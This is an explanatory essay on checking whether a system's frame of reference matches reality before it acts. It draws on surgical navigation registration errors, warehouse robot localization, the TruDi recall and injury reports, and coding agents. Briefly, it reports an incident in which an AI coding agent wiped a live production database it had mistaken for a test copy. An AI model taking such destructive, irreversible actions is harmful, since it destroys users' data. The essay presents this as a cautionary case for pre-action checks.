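# Checking an AI system's frame of reference against the real situation before it acts

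## What a frame mismatch is and what a check can do about it

A surgical navigation screen can show the tip of an instrument a few millimetres from its actual position in the patient's head. A warehouse robot can plan its route from a position estimate that is off by one aisle. A coding agent can mistake a live database for a disposable test copy and pass its address to a tool that wipes test copies.

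All of these systems act on an internal picture of the world, such as a scan, a map, or a list of names and addresses. A system's frame of reference is the set of assumptions that ties the positions, names and times in that picture to real places, objects and moments. In a frame mismatch, those assumptions are wrong, so the system can act on the wrong thing even when the picture is excellent and the reasoning is correct.

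The evidence behind the three examples is uneven. The database example rests on a developer's own account, which the AI Incident Database lists as *Incident 1676* (2026). The aisle example is a standard problem in robotics, where one laser scan can match several aisles of similar shape. *Synchronize or Reveal* (Katter, Suilen and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. The surgical example is less certain because it rests on unconfirmed reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about one navigation system for sinus surgery. Reuters counted at least 10 injured patients in them, in an article that Tuoi Tre News carried as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Most of the reports alleged that the system misinformed surgeons about the location of their instruments. The system's owner, Integra LifeSciences, denies any causal connection. Reports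 of this type indicate how serious the harm could be, but they can't establish its cause or show how often it happens.

### Mismatch, bad plan, noise

Many failures look like frame mismatches but aren't. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of where AI agents break down on long tasks, has examples that help distinguish the two. In one, somebody renames the columns of a database and the agent keeps writing queries for the old names. This is a frame mismatch, because the queries would be fine for the database as it used to be. In another, an agent moving data to a new database deletes the backup before the transfer has finished. Checking the agent's frame wouldn't help here because the plan itself is bad, and the agent could know every table involved perfectly and still lose everything.

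Sensor noise differs from a frame mismatch because it scatters readings around the true value, so averaging reduces it. Suppose a tracker's readings scatter by 1 mm (one standard deviation) and its coordinate system is shifted 4 mm to the left. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces the scatter to 0.1 mm but does not change the 4 mm offset.

Noise can, however, cause a mismatch. The same study describes a simulated robot whose gripper drops a block at random. The drop itself is noise, but it leads to a mismatch because the agent controlling the robot doesn't look again and carries on as if nothing had changed.

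### Why a wrong frame looks fine from inside

Suppose every position estimate made by the robot in the next aisle is off by the same fixed shift *s*. The robot then computes the distance between any two points *a* and *b* on its path as |(*a* + *s*) − (*b* + *s*)|. The shift cancels, leaving the correct distance, |*a* − *b*|. Angles also come out right, as does anything else the robot computes purely from relations within its own frame, so it can't detect the shift from these calculations.

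Fresh data from outside often exposes a frame mismatch, but many environments contain places that look alike, which can hide the error. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) tests a method that finds its position by looking up the stored image most similar to the current camera view. Where two places look alike, the method produces plausible positions in the wrong part of the map. A version that carried forward its accumulated estimate of where it had been stayed near the true position. The test deliberately used a stretch with this problem, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is. However, a robot that starts out wrong and trusts its history can discount good evidence for quite a while.

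For language-model agents, the frame is more often a name or an address than a set of coordinates, and the agent usually guesses it. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for grading agents' work, asks graders to trace how an unverified assumption early in a task becomes an established fact a few steps later. The steps that follow all agree with one another because they rest on the same guess. Tools act on the guess too. The database tool in the July incident worked correctly given the address it had. It wipes its scratch database at the start of every run without asking, because that is what a scratch database is for, as Madden (2026) points out in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, an article from the company behind the tool.

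An AI system's confidence and the coherence of its interpretation are weak evidence that its frame matches the real situation. Both measure how well the data fit the frame, and data can fit the wrong frame very well.

### Three kinds of check

A pre-action check is a test that runs after a system has chosen an action and before the action takes effect. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) argues for testing at that moment because of silent failures, in which an action takes effect on the wrong target and raises no error. Retries and rollbacks run only after an error message, so a silent failure never triggers them. If a check blocks the action first, the agent gets a message it can respond to and nothing in the world has changed, an outcome Althoubi calls a clean failure.

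The easiest check uses only the data that went into the frame. This internal consistency check typically computes a residual, the disagreement left between data and model after the best fit, and raises an alarm if the residual is large. It is good at catching contradictions, such as one landmark out of six that someone marked in the wrong spot, but it can't catch the shift *s* from above or any other error that leaves the internal relations intact. A surgical registration (the step that lines up the scan with the patient) can therefore have a small residual and a wrong position.

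An independent check compares the frame with information that wasn't used to build it. *StateMirror* (2026), a tool for coding agents, extracts the assumptions from a proposed command, such as that a certain test exists in a certain file, and looks them up in the current environment before the command runs. The comparison often takes a single call. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which tests agents on things that users leave unsaid, includes scenarios where a device's sound is playing through an Apple TV that has its own caption settings. Agents can call a function that returns the playback route, but agents built on eight models failed to check the route in 73% of the scenarios of this type.

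How much an independent check helps depends on what it compares. The newest version of Madden's database tool stores a marker in each database that records the version of its structure, and a planned change won't run if the marker doesn't match. Madden presents this as protection against a wrong connection string, which it is when the wrong database is at a different version. If a test copy and a live database are at the same version, their markers match and the change would run on either.

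The best numbers on the gap between a system's own checks and outside ones come from Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*. They had AI agents write programs for five kinds of task, together with runtime checks on whatever the programs relied on. Then they changed the environment and let the programs run alone. In two arcade games and a simulated server-management task, the programs' own checks stayed silent on 52%, 55% and 64% of the resulting failures. A one-line rule on the outcome (raise an alarm if successes fall below half of the usual average) missed 7%, 9% and 8% of the same failures. That rule needs an outcome to look at, so it comes too late to be a pre-action check, and in a fourth task, where the programs had no way to observe whether they had succeeded, it wasn't available at all. There the programs' own checks missed 89%. (In the fifth they caught all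 eight failures.)

Self-written checks can be improved. Cao and colleagues found that most misses occurred because the checks tested too few of the relations in the programs' own records. Adding other relations, even at random, removed most of the misses. When they told one agent that its checks were the only thing that would call it back, its misses in one of the games fell from 69% to 6%. Under the standard instructions, agents mostly checked what they already had in mind, so they were unlikely to discover that they were focused on the wrong thing.

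The remaining option is a probe, a small, reversible action whose result would differ if the frame were wrong. Katter and colleagues work out how to plan probes for the robot in the aisles. The robot keeps a list of every position and heading that its scans allow. For each entry, a model of the warehouse predicts where a move would lead and whether the robot would then observe a passage, a junction or a blocked path. A planner searches for a sequence of moves that will leave at most a chosen number of entries on the list, whatever the robot observes along the way. Suppose that driving forward one zone leads to a junction from aisle 3 and to more passage from aisle 4. The robot drives forward, observes a junction, and removes aisle 4 from the list.

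The same trick works on databases. An agent can write a harmless, uniquely named entry through the address it assumes belongs to the test copy, then look for that entry in the live database. If the entry is there, both addresses lead to the same database, so the agent deletes the entry and stops.

Probes cannot separate two candidates that would give identical observations after every possible move. The robot can still make moves that would take it to the same spot from either candidate position, after which the difference no longer matters. This is what "synchronize" refers to in the paper's title. A more serious limit is that the guarantee holds only while the true position is on the list. If the robot has already ruled out the correct aisle, it will use its probes to choose among wrong ones, unless it observes something inconsistent with all of them.

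### Misses, false alarms and rare events

A check can miss a wrong frame or raise a false alarm that stops a right one. The check or the system can also abstain, declining to give a verdict because the evidence is unclear. Althoubi's checker for shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) abstains on a class of command options that it can't reliably look up, which cut its false alarms from 10.0% to 7.0% of valid commands. Detection didn't fall, because the test set contained no errors of that class, but in real use some would slip through. Somebody still has to decide what happens to an action after an abstention. Althoubi lets it proceed, which is reasonable for a file search but much less so for a drill.

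Now suppose a system takes 10,000 actions, and 50 of them rest on a mismatch. A check catches 95% of those and falsely stops 10% of the rest, close to what Althoubi measured for invalid commands (95.8% and 10.0%). On average:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| No mismatch | 995 | 8,955 | 9,950 |
| Total | 1,042.5 | 8,957.5 | 10,000 |

The check raises about 1,040 alarms, and about 48 of them are real. That's under 5%.

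The share of a check's alarms that are correct depends on how common the problem is, so a check that catches 95% of bad actions may be right in far fewer than 95% of its alarms. In Althoubi's test set, four out of five commands were invalid, and 97.5% of the alarms were correct. With the same detection and false-alarm rates but only one bad action in 200, nearly all the alarms would be false.

Catching all 50 mismatches would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 4.6% to 4.8%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 32%. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that detect computer break-ins. The same problem arises wherever the target is rare, as in car collision warnings (*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning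 Systems*) and predictions of violent crime (*The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, 2026). *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* notes that frequent false alarms can also lead operators to ignore the automation altogether.

Although most alarms are false, an alarm is still useful because it raises the chance that an action rests on a mismatch from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 22. A pass lowers that chance to about 1 in 3,600. It is therefore reasonable to run a second, more resource-intensive check on the 1,040 flagged actions and skip the other roughly 9,000. If the second check has the same error rates, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, about 31% of the actions it flags will be real mismatches. The share will be lower if the second check reads the same data in the same way, because it will mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

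### When a check pays

A check is worth running when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

where *p* is the chance of a mismatch, *d* the detection rate, *L* the loss that a caught mismatch avoids, *c* the cost of running the check once, *f* the false alarm rate and *F* the cost of one false alarm. The left side is what the check saves on an average action, and the right side is what it costs.

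We can use the rates from the example and measure everything in minutes of work. Althoubi's checks take about 2.5 milliseconds, so *c* is practically zero. We'll assume each false alarm takes a person 5 minutes to clear.

If a wrong action can be undone in half an hour, the check saves 0.005 × 0.95 × 30 ≈ 0.14 minutes per action but uses 0.995 × 0.10 × 5 ≈ 0.50 minutes. It is faster to skip the check and fix the errors afterward.

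If the action can't be undone and somebody has to spend 40 hours rebuilding what was lost, the check saves 0.005 × 0.95 × 2,400 = 11.4 minutes per action and still takes only 0.50. That is more than twenty times as much time saved as used. At these rates, the check breaks even when the loss is about 21 times the time taken by a false alarm, which here is an hour and three quarters. A punctured artery is clearly more than 21 times as bad as five minutes of re-checking. Backups make *L* smaller. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that they saved part of the data in the July incident.

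A check isn't always worthwhile, even when an action is irreversible. With the 40-hour loss, the check takes more time than it saves on average once mismatches are rarer than about 1 in 4,600 actions. But *p* is usually the number people know least about, because silent failures produce no error message. The formula also treats each action as independent, although a wrong frame tends to stay wrong. A robot in the wrong aisle will make its next twenty moves there too, so catching the mismatch early prevents more than one mistake.

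The harm from a false alarm is also easy to underestimate, because an interruption can do more than waste time. Althoubi argues that a false alarm sets a software agent back by one step. If that step takes 10 seconds, the check breaks even at a loss of three and a half minutes and is worth running on nearly everything. But *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* examined a critic model that was very good at predicting which agent runs would fail (0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Letting it intervene had effects ranging from none to a 26-point drop in performance, because the interruptions derailed runs that would have succeeded.

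When mismatches are rare, acting on every alarm is therefore wasteful, but ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma in network security. The cost rule suggests sorting by action instead, letting easily undone actions through and interrupting only for the rest. Madden's tool does roughly this. It labels every planned database change by type, and its update command asks for consent only when a change would destroy data.

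## Surgical navigation: when a good fit hides a wrong position

Surgical navigation systems show the tip of an instrument on a scan of the patient's head, which helps surgeons who work deep in the sinuses or under the surface of the brain. Surgeons can't undo a cut into an artery, so the frame of reference is worth checking before they cut. Most systems have a built-in check, a number in millimetres that shows how closely the scan fits the patient. Researchers have studied in unusual detail what this number can detect, and it misses some of the worst errors.

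*Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck* (Taleb, Guigou and colleagues, 2023) puts the largest acceptable error at 2 mm for operations that guide an instrument to a precise point in the brain. Its limit is 0.5 mm for cochlear implants, where the drill passes beside the facial nerve.

### From the scan to the screen

Labadie and Fitzpatrick, in *Image-Guided Surgery*, a textbook for ear, nose and throat surgeons, describe a procedure that differs little from one maker to the next. With markers and an infrared camera, it goes like this:

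1. Staff fix markers to the patient's head and take a CT or MRI scan. The markers can be stickers on the skin or screws in the skull. Someone (or a program) finds the centre of each marker in the scan, which gives a list of positions in the scan's coordinates.
2. In the operating room, the team clamps the head and attaches a reference array, a small frame with reflective spheres, to the clamp. The camera measures every other position relative to this array, so it doesn't matter if somebody bumps the camera.
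3. The surgeon touches each marker with a probe that carries spheres of its own. The system has a stored value for the distance and direction from the spheres to the tip, so it can compute the position of the tip. This gives a second list of positions, in the array's coordinates.
4. A program finds the rotation and shift that bring the two lists as close together as possible. This is the registration.
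5. During the operation, the camera follows the instrument. The system computes the position of its tip, uses the registration to convert it to the scan's coordinates, and draws crosshairs there.

There are variants. Some systems track instruments with an electromagnetic field, and some match the surface of the face instead of separate markers.

In step 4, the program finds the rotation *R* and shift *t* that minimize the sum of |*Rx*ᵢ + *t* − *y*ᵢ|² over all markers, where *x*ᵢ is the position of marker *i* in the scan and *y*ᵢ is its position in the operating room. It subtracts each list's average position from the positions in that list, finds the rotation that best lines up the two sets of results, and then chooses the shift that brings the two averages together. *Introduction to Fiducial Registration for Medical Applications* (Fitzpatrick, 2015) does all this in six lines of code.

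The crosshairs are in the right place only if the registration matches the scan to the head, the head has not moved relative to the array, and the stored position of the instrument's tip is correct. The number on the screen comes from step 4, so it mostly concerns the registration at one moment early in the operation.

### The error on the screen and the error that matters

In this field, a marker is called a "fiducial", and the three main error terms come from the Vanderbilt University group that included Fitzpatrick.

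Fiducial localization error (FLE) is the distance between the measured position of a marker and its true position. Nobody can observe it directly because the true position is unknown.

Fiducial registration error (FRE) is the root-mean-square distance between matching markers after the fit. The navigation system usually displays this residual on the screen.

Target registration error (TRE) is the distance between the true position of some other point, such as the edge of a tumour, and the position that the registration gives for it. This is the error that can hurt the patient. Surgeons usually can't measure it during an operation because the target is out of reach, whereas the FRE is available as soon as the program finds a fit. According to Western University's course notes *Errors in Rigid Registration*, that is why nearly all clinical systems display the FRE.

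Two formulas connect these errors. With *N* markers, and with each squared error standing for its average over many registrations,

FRE² = (1 − 2/*N*) × FLE²

TRE² ≈ (FLE²/*N*) × [1 + ⅓ (*d*₁²/*f*₁² + *d*₂²/*f*₂² + *d*₃²/*f*₃²)]

The numbers 1 to 3 refer to the principal axes of the marker layout, three perpendicular lines through its centre that follow the directions in which the markers spread. *d*₁ is the distance from the target to the first axis, and *f*₁ is the root-mean-square distance from the markers to the same axis. So *d*/*f* measures how far the target is from an axis compared with the markers.

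The factor 1 − 2/*N* comes from counting. The positions of *N* markers consist of 3*N* coordinates, each with its own error. A rotation and a shift together have six adjustable numbers, which are fitted to absorb as much of the error as possible. This leaves 3*N* − 6 parts out of 3*N*, or 1 − 2/*N* of the total. The absorbed error ends up in the registration, where it displaces the target.

With four markers and an FLE of 1 mm, the expected FRE is √0.5, or about 0.7 mm. At the centre of the markers, every *d* is zero, so the TRE is √(1/4) = 0.5 mm. Where *d* is twice *f* on every axis, each fraction is 4, the bracket comes to 5, and the TRE is √(5/4), or about 1.1 mm.

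Now leave the target where it is and change the markers:

| Markers (FLE of 1 mm) | FRE on the screen | TRE at the centre of the markers | TRE at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.71 mm | 0.50 mm | 1.12 mm |
| Four, half as far apart | 0.71 mm | 0.50 mm | 2.06 mm |
| Ten, spread like the first four | 0.89 mm | 0.32 mm | 0.71 mm |

Moving the markers closer together nearly doubles the error at the target but doesn't change the fiducial registration error (FRE) shown on the screen. Adding six markers improves the registration even though the FRE gets worse. A surgeon who compared the three layouts by FRE would pick one of the first two and couldn't tell which of them was better.

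The second formula is useful before the operation because it shows where to put the markers. In a 2001 article for neurosurgeons, Fitzpatrick and colleagues reduced it to four rules: avoid placing the markers in a line, use more of them, keep them far apart, and centre them on the target. Gene Barnett, a neurosurgeon who commented on the article, wrote that the display's crisp crosshairs and readings in hundredths of a millimetre made surgeons want to believe "that what they see is what they get".

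### When all the markers move together

Both formulas assume that each marker's error is random and independent of the others. Suppose all four markers have moved 5 mm to the left since the scan. Their measured positions are then *Rx*ᵢ + *t* + *s*, where *R* and *t* are the correct rotation and shift and *s* is the 5 mm movement. The program fits these positions with the rotation *R* and the shift *t* + *s*. The residual is zero, but the registration is wrong by 5 mm at every point in the head. With 1 mm of random error added, the expected FRE is 0.7 mm, the same as if the markers had not moved.

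If only one of the four markers had moved by 5 mm, the fit would have hidden less of the movement. On average over markers and directions, half of the squared displacement would remain in the residual, raising the expected FRE from 0.7 to about 1.9 mm. But this case is less serious, because moving one marker out of four shifts the registration by only 1.25 mm at the centre of the layout.

Skin doesn't slide as neatly as this, but stickers on the same patch of scalp can move in roughly the same direction. Taleb and colleagues note that skin movement during the scan or the registration can cause errors of millimetres. Screws in the skull avoid the problem, but they require a small operation before the main one.

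Thompson, Dowrick and colleagues (2021), in *Are fiducial registration error and target registration error correlated?*, tested shared errors in a simulator they had built for teaching. In each of about 200 registrations, they added the same random displacement to every marker. The average TRE was higher than in registrations without the displacement, while the FRE was about the same.

Their real-world example is a probe with a wrong stored tip position, which affects every marker the surgeon touches. The notes from Western University state that such a consistent error does not harm the registration. Both can be right, depending on how the surgeon holds the probe and which instrument they navigate with. If the surgeon holds the probe at the same angle throughout and also navigates with it, the error that shifted the markers also shifts the tip, and the two cancel. If the surgeon switches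 to an instrument with a correct stored tip, its position on the screen is off by the full error of the probe. If the angle of the probe varies from one marker to the next, the errors differ between markers, and part of them appears in the residual.

### Why a lower residual isn't good news

The FRE is a poor guide even without shared errors, when the errors are as random as the formulas assume.

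*Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated* (Fitzpatrick, 2009) proves that, for a given system and a given level of normally distributed FLE, no measure of how well the markers fit carries any information about the current patient's TRE. A lower FRE than usual therefore doesn't make a lower TRE more likely. The proof is "to first order", meaning that it neglects terms that are tiny when the errors are small compared with the distances between markers. Simulations without this approximation gave the same result. One that Fitzpatrick describes in the 2015 course used four markers on top of the head, a target near the base of the skull and an FLE of 1 mm. Over 100,000 registrations, the correlation between FRE and TRE was 0.004.

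A good fit can hide a wrong position because the fit absorbs part of the error in the marker positions. Only this absorbed part displaces the target, while the fiducial registration error (FRE) measures only what is left over. When the marker errors are normally distributed, equally large in all directions and independent between markers, the two parts are statistically independent, so knowing one does not help to estimate the other.

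Fitzpatrick concluded that surgeons should stop using such measures to judge a patient's registration before operating. *Registration Metrics*, part of University College London's MPHY0026 course, says that a surgeon should never assume it's safe to cut closer to an artery because today's FRE is low, and that researchers should not present an FRE as the accuracy of their system.

Shamir and Joskowicz (2011), in *Geometrical analysis of registration errors in point-based rigid-body registration using invariants*, found no correlation between fit error and target error for a broader set of error types that they consider realistic, regardless of where the target was and how many markers there were. In simulations on clinical data, where the errors departed somewhat from those types, the correlation was still low. So the result doesn't seem to depend on errors being perfectly normally distributed.

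The phrase "a given level of FLE" matters more, because in practice the level varies. One person places the probe carefully and another is in a hurry, and larger marker errors tend to raise both the FRE and the TRE. Fitzpatrick suspects that this is why people believe the two are correlated. If you plot simulated registrations with FLEs of 2, 4, 6 and 8 mm together, the points trend upward, although there is no trend within any one level. The FRE is therefore some evidence of the FLE level, but weak evidence. Thompson and colleagues varied the random error tenfold in their simulator and found no significant relationship between FRE and TRE in 205 registrations. Users were also changing the number and layout of the markers, which probably obscured any relationship further, since extra markers raise the FRE and lower the TRE.

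Fitzpatrick does defend using a very high FRE as a warning. An FRE far above the usual value indicates that a marker has moved or that the system is broken, and the surgeon shouldn't trust it. We can calculate how well such an alarm would work with four markers. When the FLE is 1 mm, chance alone spreads the FRE from about 0.4 to 1.0 mm in nine out of ten registrations. An alarm set at the upper end of this range would stop 5% of normal registrations. If the FLE doubles to 2 mm, the alarm goes off in nearly 80% of cases, so it detects sloppy probing fairly well. But if the FLE stays at 1 mm and all the markers move 5 mm together, the alarm goes off in 5% of cases, the same as when nothing is wrong.

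The FRE is also useful when averaged over many registrations with the same equipment. Rearranging the first formula gives FLE² = FRE² × *N*/(*N* − 2), and putting this FLE into the second formula gives the typical TRE for any marker layout. The TRE for an individual patient may still differ from this typical value.

Trying to lower the residual can make the registration less accurate. Fitzpatrick describes a commercial system that flags the marker with the largest residual as "marginal", which encourages the surgeon to drop it. In his simulations of 1,000 registrations, dropping the worst marker lowered the average FRE but raised the average TRE, though he notes that nobody has proved this in general. Usually the marker has the largest residual only by chance, and it still carries information, so touching it again is better than dropping it. In a demonstration on a dummy head with one badly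 measured marker, re-measuring that marker enlarged the region where the predicted error was below 1 mm.

### Touching a landmark

The traditional independent check takes a few seconds. The surgeon puts the tip of the tracked probe on a point that is easy to identify on both the patient and the scan, such as the corner of an eye or the edge of a tooth, and looks at where the crosshairs appear. *Registration Sanity Check for AR-guided Surgical Interventions* (Condino, Cutolo and colleagues, 2023) explains that the distance between the crosshairs and the landmark is a direct estimate of the TRE at that point. This check reveals the 5 mm shift that doesn't show up in the residual, provided that the landmark didn't move with the markers, so a tooth or a piece of exposed bone is a better choice than another spot on the same scalp.

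Checking a single landmark reveals little about the error far away from it. If the registration is correct at the bridge of the nose but rotated by 2° around it, touching the bridge of the nose shows no error, yet a target 80 mm deeper is off by 2.8 mm. Condino and colleagues recommend checking at least three points that are close to the target and don't lie on a line, because the target registration error (TRE) changes slowly within a small region and three such points expose a rotation. They also report that surgeons usually check one landmark, once, right after the registration. Good landmarks are hard to find, and repeating the check takes operating time.

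The timing matters because the frame of reference can become wrong later in the operation. If the head slips in the clamp or somebody leans on the reference array, the array is no longer in the same position relative to the head. The camera still tracks the instrument accurately relative to the array, and the FRE from the start of the operation doesn't change.

*Computer-Assisted Cranial Surgery Navigation Accuracy* (Morris, Tai and colleagues, 2018) describes such cases at one hospital. In an initial survey, staff reported causes that included shifts of the reference, shifts of the patient in the head frame and poor choices in the registration. Over the next nine months, staff reported accuracy problems in 5 of 259 operations, or 1.9% (the abstract gives 1.3%). In three of the five, the surgeon had recorded checkpoints, which are positions saved with the probe while the registration was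 still good. Touching the checkpoints again restored accuracy in two of those three.

A checkpoint can detect movement that happens after it is saved, but not an error that was already there, so it isn't a substitute for anatomical landmarks. Suppose the checkpoint is a small hole drilled in the skull after the scan. The hole doesn't appear in the scan, so the system records its position through the existing registration. If the registration is already wrong by 5 mm, the recorded position is wrong by 5 mm too, and the hole will match it at every check unless something moves.

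### Overlaying vessels and bone

Some surgical microscopes give surgeons another way to check the registration. They can project structures from the scan, such as blood vessels, into the eyepiece, on top of the real view. If the registration is right, the projected vessels lie on the real ones. The surgeon can compare many points at once without picking up a probe.

*Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies* (Bopp, Corr and colleagues, 2022) reports on 293 consecutive patients who had this check before the surgeon began removing the suspected tumour or other lesion. Registration was automatic, using a CT scanner in the operating room, and was about as accurate as current technology allows. In the patients registered before the first incision, the average TRE was 0.84 mm, measured on three skin markers that were not used for registration.

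| Structure compared | Cases | Misaligned | Average shift to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges of bone | 85 | 2 | 6.3 mm |
| Vessels on the brain's surface | 242 | 43 | 3.0 mm |
| Surface of the brain | 40 | 2 | 5.3 mm |

The images were too poor to judge in 18 of the 242 vessel cases. The surgeon found a misalignment in 43 of the other 224, or 19%. The average and spread for the two bone cases imply that one was off by about 1 mm and the other by about 11 mm, whereas the initial error never exceeded 2.5 mm in the patients for whom the team measured it.

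Bopp and colleagues suspect that the bone cases came from handling the reference array. The team has to remove and reattach its upper part when switching between sterile and non-sterile versions, and a fold or pull in the surgical drape can leave it in a slightly different position, creating a frame mismatch.

The vessel cases are more mixed. Once the surgeon opens the membrane around the brain, fluid drains out and the brain can sink or swell. The scan may still match the skull perfectly after the vessels have moved by several millimetres, and checking it against bone won't reveal the movement. For a target in the brain, the landmark should be in the brain as well. In all 43 cases the scan no longer showed the surgeon where things were, but not every case was therefore a failed registration.

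The 19% is much higher than the 1.9% from Morris and colleagues, probably in part because Bopp and colleagues looked for a misalignment in every patient, while Morris and colleagues counted problems that staff noticed and reported. Bopp and colleagues also counted brain movement, and the two hospitals differed in equipment and patients. Even so, the comparison gives some idea of how many mismatches may go unreported when nobody checks for them.

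The series doesn't show how many misalignments the overlay missed, because one surgeon judged all the cases by eye, with no second measurement. In an experiment by Condino and colleagues, viewers found some directions of error harder to notice than others. Depth is a particular weakness, since the surgeon can slide and rotate the overlay only within the plane in focus, and a registration that is too deep or too shallow can look fine from above. The microscope also needs its own calibration, and an error there would make a good registration look bad. For these reasons, Bopp and colleagues check the overlay in several places and, after a correction, check the new registration with the pointer.

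### The TruDi recall: one instrument in the wrong place

The TruDi Navigation System guides ear, nose and throat surgeons through the sinuses, which lie close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries. In September 2023 its supplier Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, told hospitals to stop using it with one instrument, a scraping tool called a curette. With certain versions of the software, the screen showed the tip of the curette in the wrong place, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023). The notice lists possible consequences including a leak of the fluid around the brain, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull. The recall covered 141 units, and the remedy was a new software version. The FDA gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and doesn't mention AI.

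The problem concerned a particular curette, so it looks like an instrument offset, which affects only one tool, and not a registration error, which affects every instrument in the same way. The *Glossary of Computer-Assisted Implant Surgery and Related Terms* makes the same distinction for dental surgery, where patient registration aligns the anatomy with its image and instrument registration aligns each tool with its own model.

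The usual checks can miss an instrument offset. The fiducial registration error (FRE) is calculated from the markers, so it can't reveal an offset in the curette. Touching a landmark with the standard probe tests only the registration and the probe. To test the curette, the surgeon has to touch the landmark with it.

If the crosshairs are off, the surgeon can find out which error it is by keeping the tip on the landmark and tilting the handle in different directions. An instrument offset is fixed to the tool, so the crosshairs move as the tool turns, whereas a registration error leaves them at the same wrong point. Touching the landmark with another instrument provides another check. Researchers who want to measure registration error alone can leave the tool out. *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over* does this by locating the targets in a CT scan,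 so no error in a probe's tip can affect the result.

The TruDi system has performed well in ordinary use. UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024) summarizes a study of version 2.3 in routine operations. Surgeons saved snapshots at known anatomical sites, and an experienced surgeon later estimated the error in each one. The team also calculated the error independently, using the system's log. The TRE was below 1 mm in 80% of the measurements, and the average was below 1.5 mm at every site. Registrations by experienced surgeons were more accurate than those by trainees, but the least experienced person in the room often does the registration.

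This doesn't contradict the recall. The averages describe typical performance, and one instrument can have an offset with one software version even when the averages for everything else are good. A study of routine cases also can't rule out a rare, large error of the type that would injure someone.

### The injury reports and the question of AI

The injury reports Reuters counted also concern the TruDi system but are separate from the recall. According to the Reuters investigation in Tuoi Tre News, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years the system was on the market without AI. Acclarent added a machine-learning feature in 2021. By early 2026 there were reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, roughly nine times as many per year as before. The reported injuries include fluid leaking from the nose, a punctured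 skull base and two strokes after damage to a major artery.

The same surgeon operated on both stroke patients, in June 2022 and May 2023, and both have sued in Texas. One suit alleges that the system "misled and misdirected" him. The patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery. If that is true, a frame mismatch could explain it, but a surgeon can also lose track of an artery while the display is correct. Reuters couldn't see the records, which are under a court's protective order. The recall doesn't settle the question either, because it concerned a curette, while the lawsuits concern sinuplasties, which widen the opening of a sinus with a balloon.

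Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says that it distributed the system but didn't design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong.

That fairly describes what such a report can establish. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail and that several can concern the same incident. The rise in numbers is also hard to interpret, because nobody can turn the counts into a rate per operation without knowing how many operations used the system before and after 2021. Hospitals and lawyers may report more once a product is in the news. A software update usually changes many things at once, so even if an update did make the display less accurate, the AI feature would be only one possible cause, as the curette recall illustrates.

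The AI's function makes its link to the injuries harder to judge. Acclarent says the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy in the scan and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon has chosen. Most of the injury reports instead allege an error in the instrument's location. A mislabelled structure or a bad path could mislead a surgeon, but neither would obviously move the crosshairs. The features may interact in a way that isn't in the public description, and the lawsuits may show whether they do.

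None of this rules out the system as a cause, and a ninefold rise in reports is a good reason to investigate. Investigators would need the scan, registration, software version and position log from each operation, along with any landmark checks the surgeon made. The Houston team could calculate the error after the operation from the log and a snapshot at a known landmark. For an injured patient, the same two records could show whether the crosshairs were wrong. Finding out whether AI was responsible would take more, such as replaying the case with the feature switched off.

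## Can people tell a good registration from a bad one?

Researchers need cases with a known right answer to find out how many misalignments a surgeon misses when judging by eye, as in the series by Bopp and colleagues. A group at Johns Hopkins University has been running such experiments since 2023. Participants look at a computed match between an X-ray and a CT scan and decide whether it is good enough for a surgical step to go ahead.

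*Automated quality assurance of rigid brain CT/MR image registration* notes that many radiotherapy clinics, too, still judge their registrations mainly by eye, and that time pressure can limit how thoroughly they check.

### Matching an X-ray to a CT scan

Surgeons often take X-rays while operating on the pelvis or spine. An X-ray shows where the bones are now, but only in two dimensions, while a CT scan taken before the operation shows their full three-dimensional shape. 2D/3D registration connects the two by finding the position of the scanned bone that would produce the X-ray.

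The program starts with a guess about the bone's position and rotation relative to the X-ray machine, each described by three numbers. It then uses the CT scan to compute the X-ray that the machine would take of a bone placed that way, called a digitally reconstructed radiograph (DRR). The program compares the DRR with the real X-ray, adjusts the six numbers, and repeats until the two images are as similar as it can make them.

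The true position is unknown during surgery. In *Misjudging the Machine*, Cho, Taylor and Unberath (2024) conclude that errors can't be detected automatically and propose that a person verify the result. The person sees the outline of the simulated X-ray drawn over the real one and accepts the registration if the outline follows the edges of the bone.

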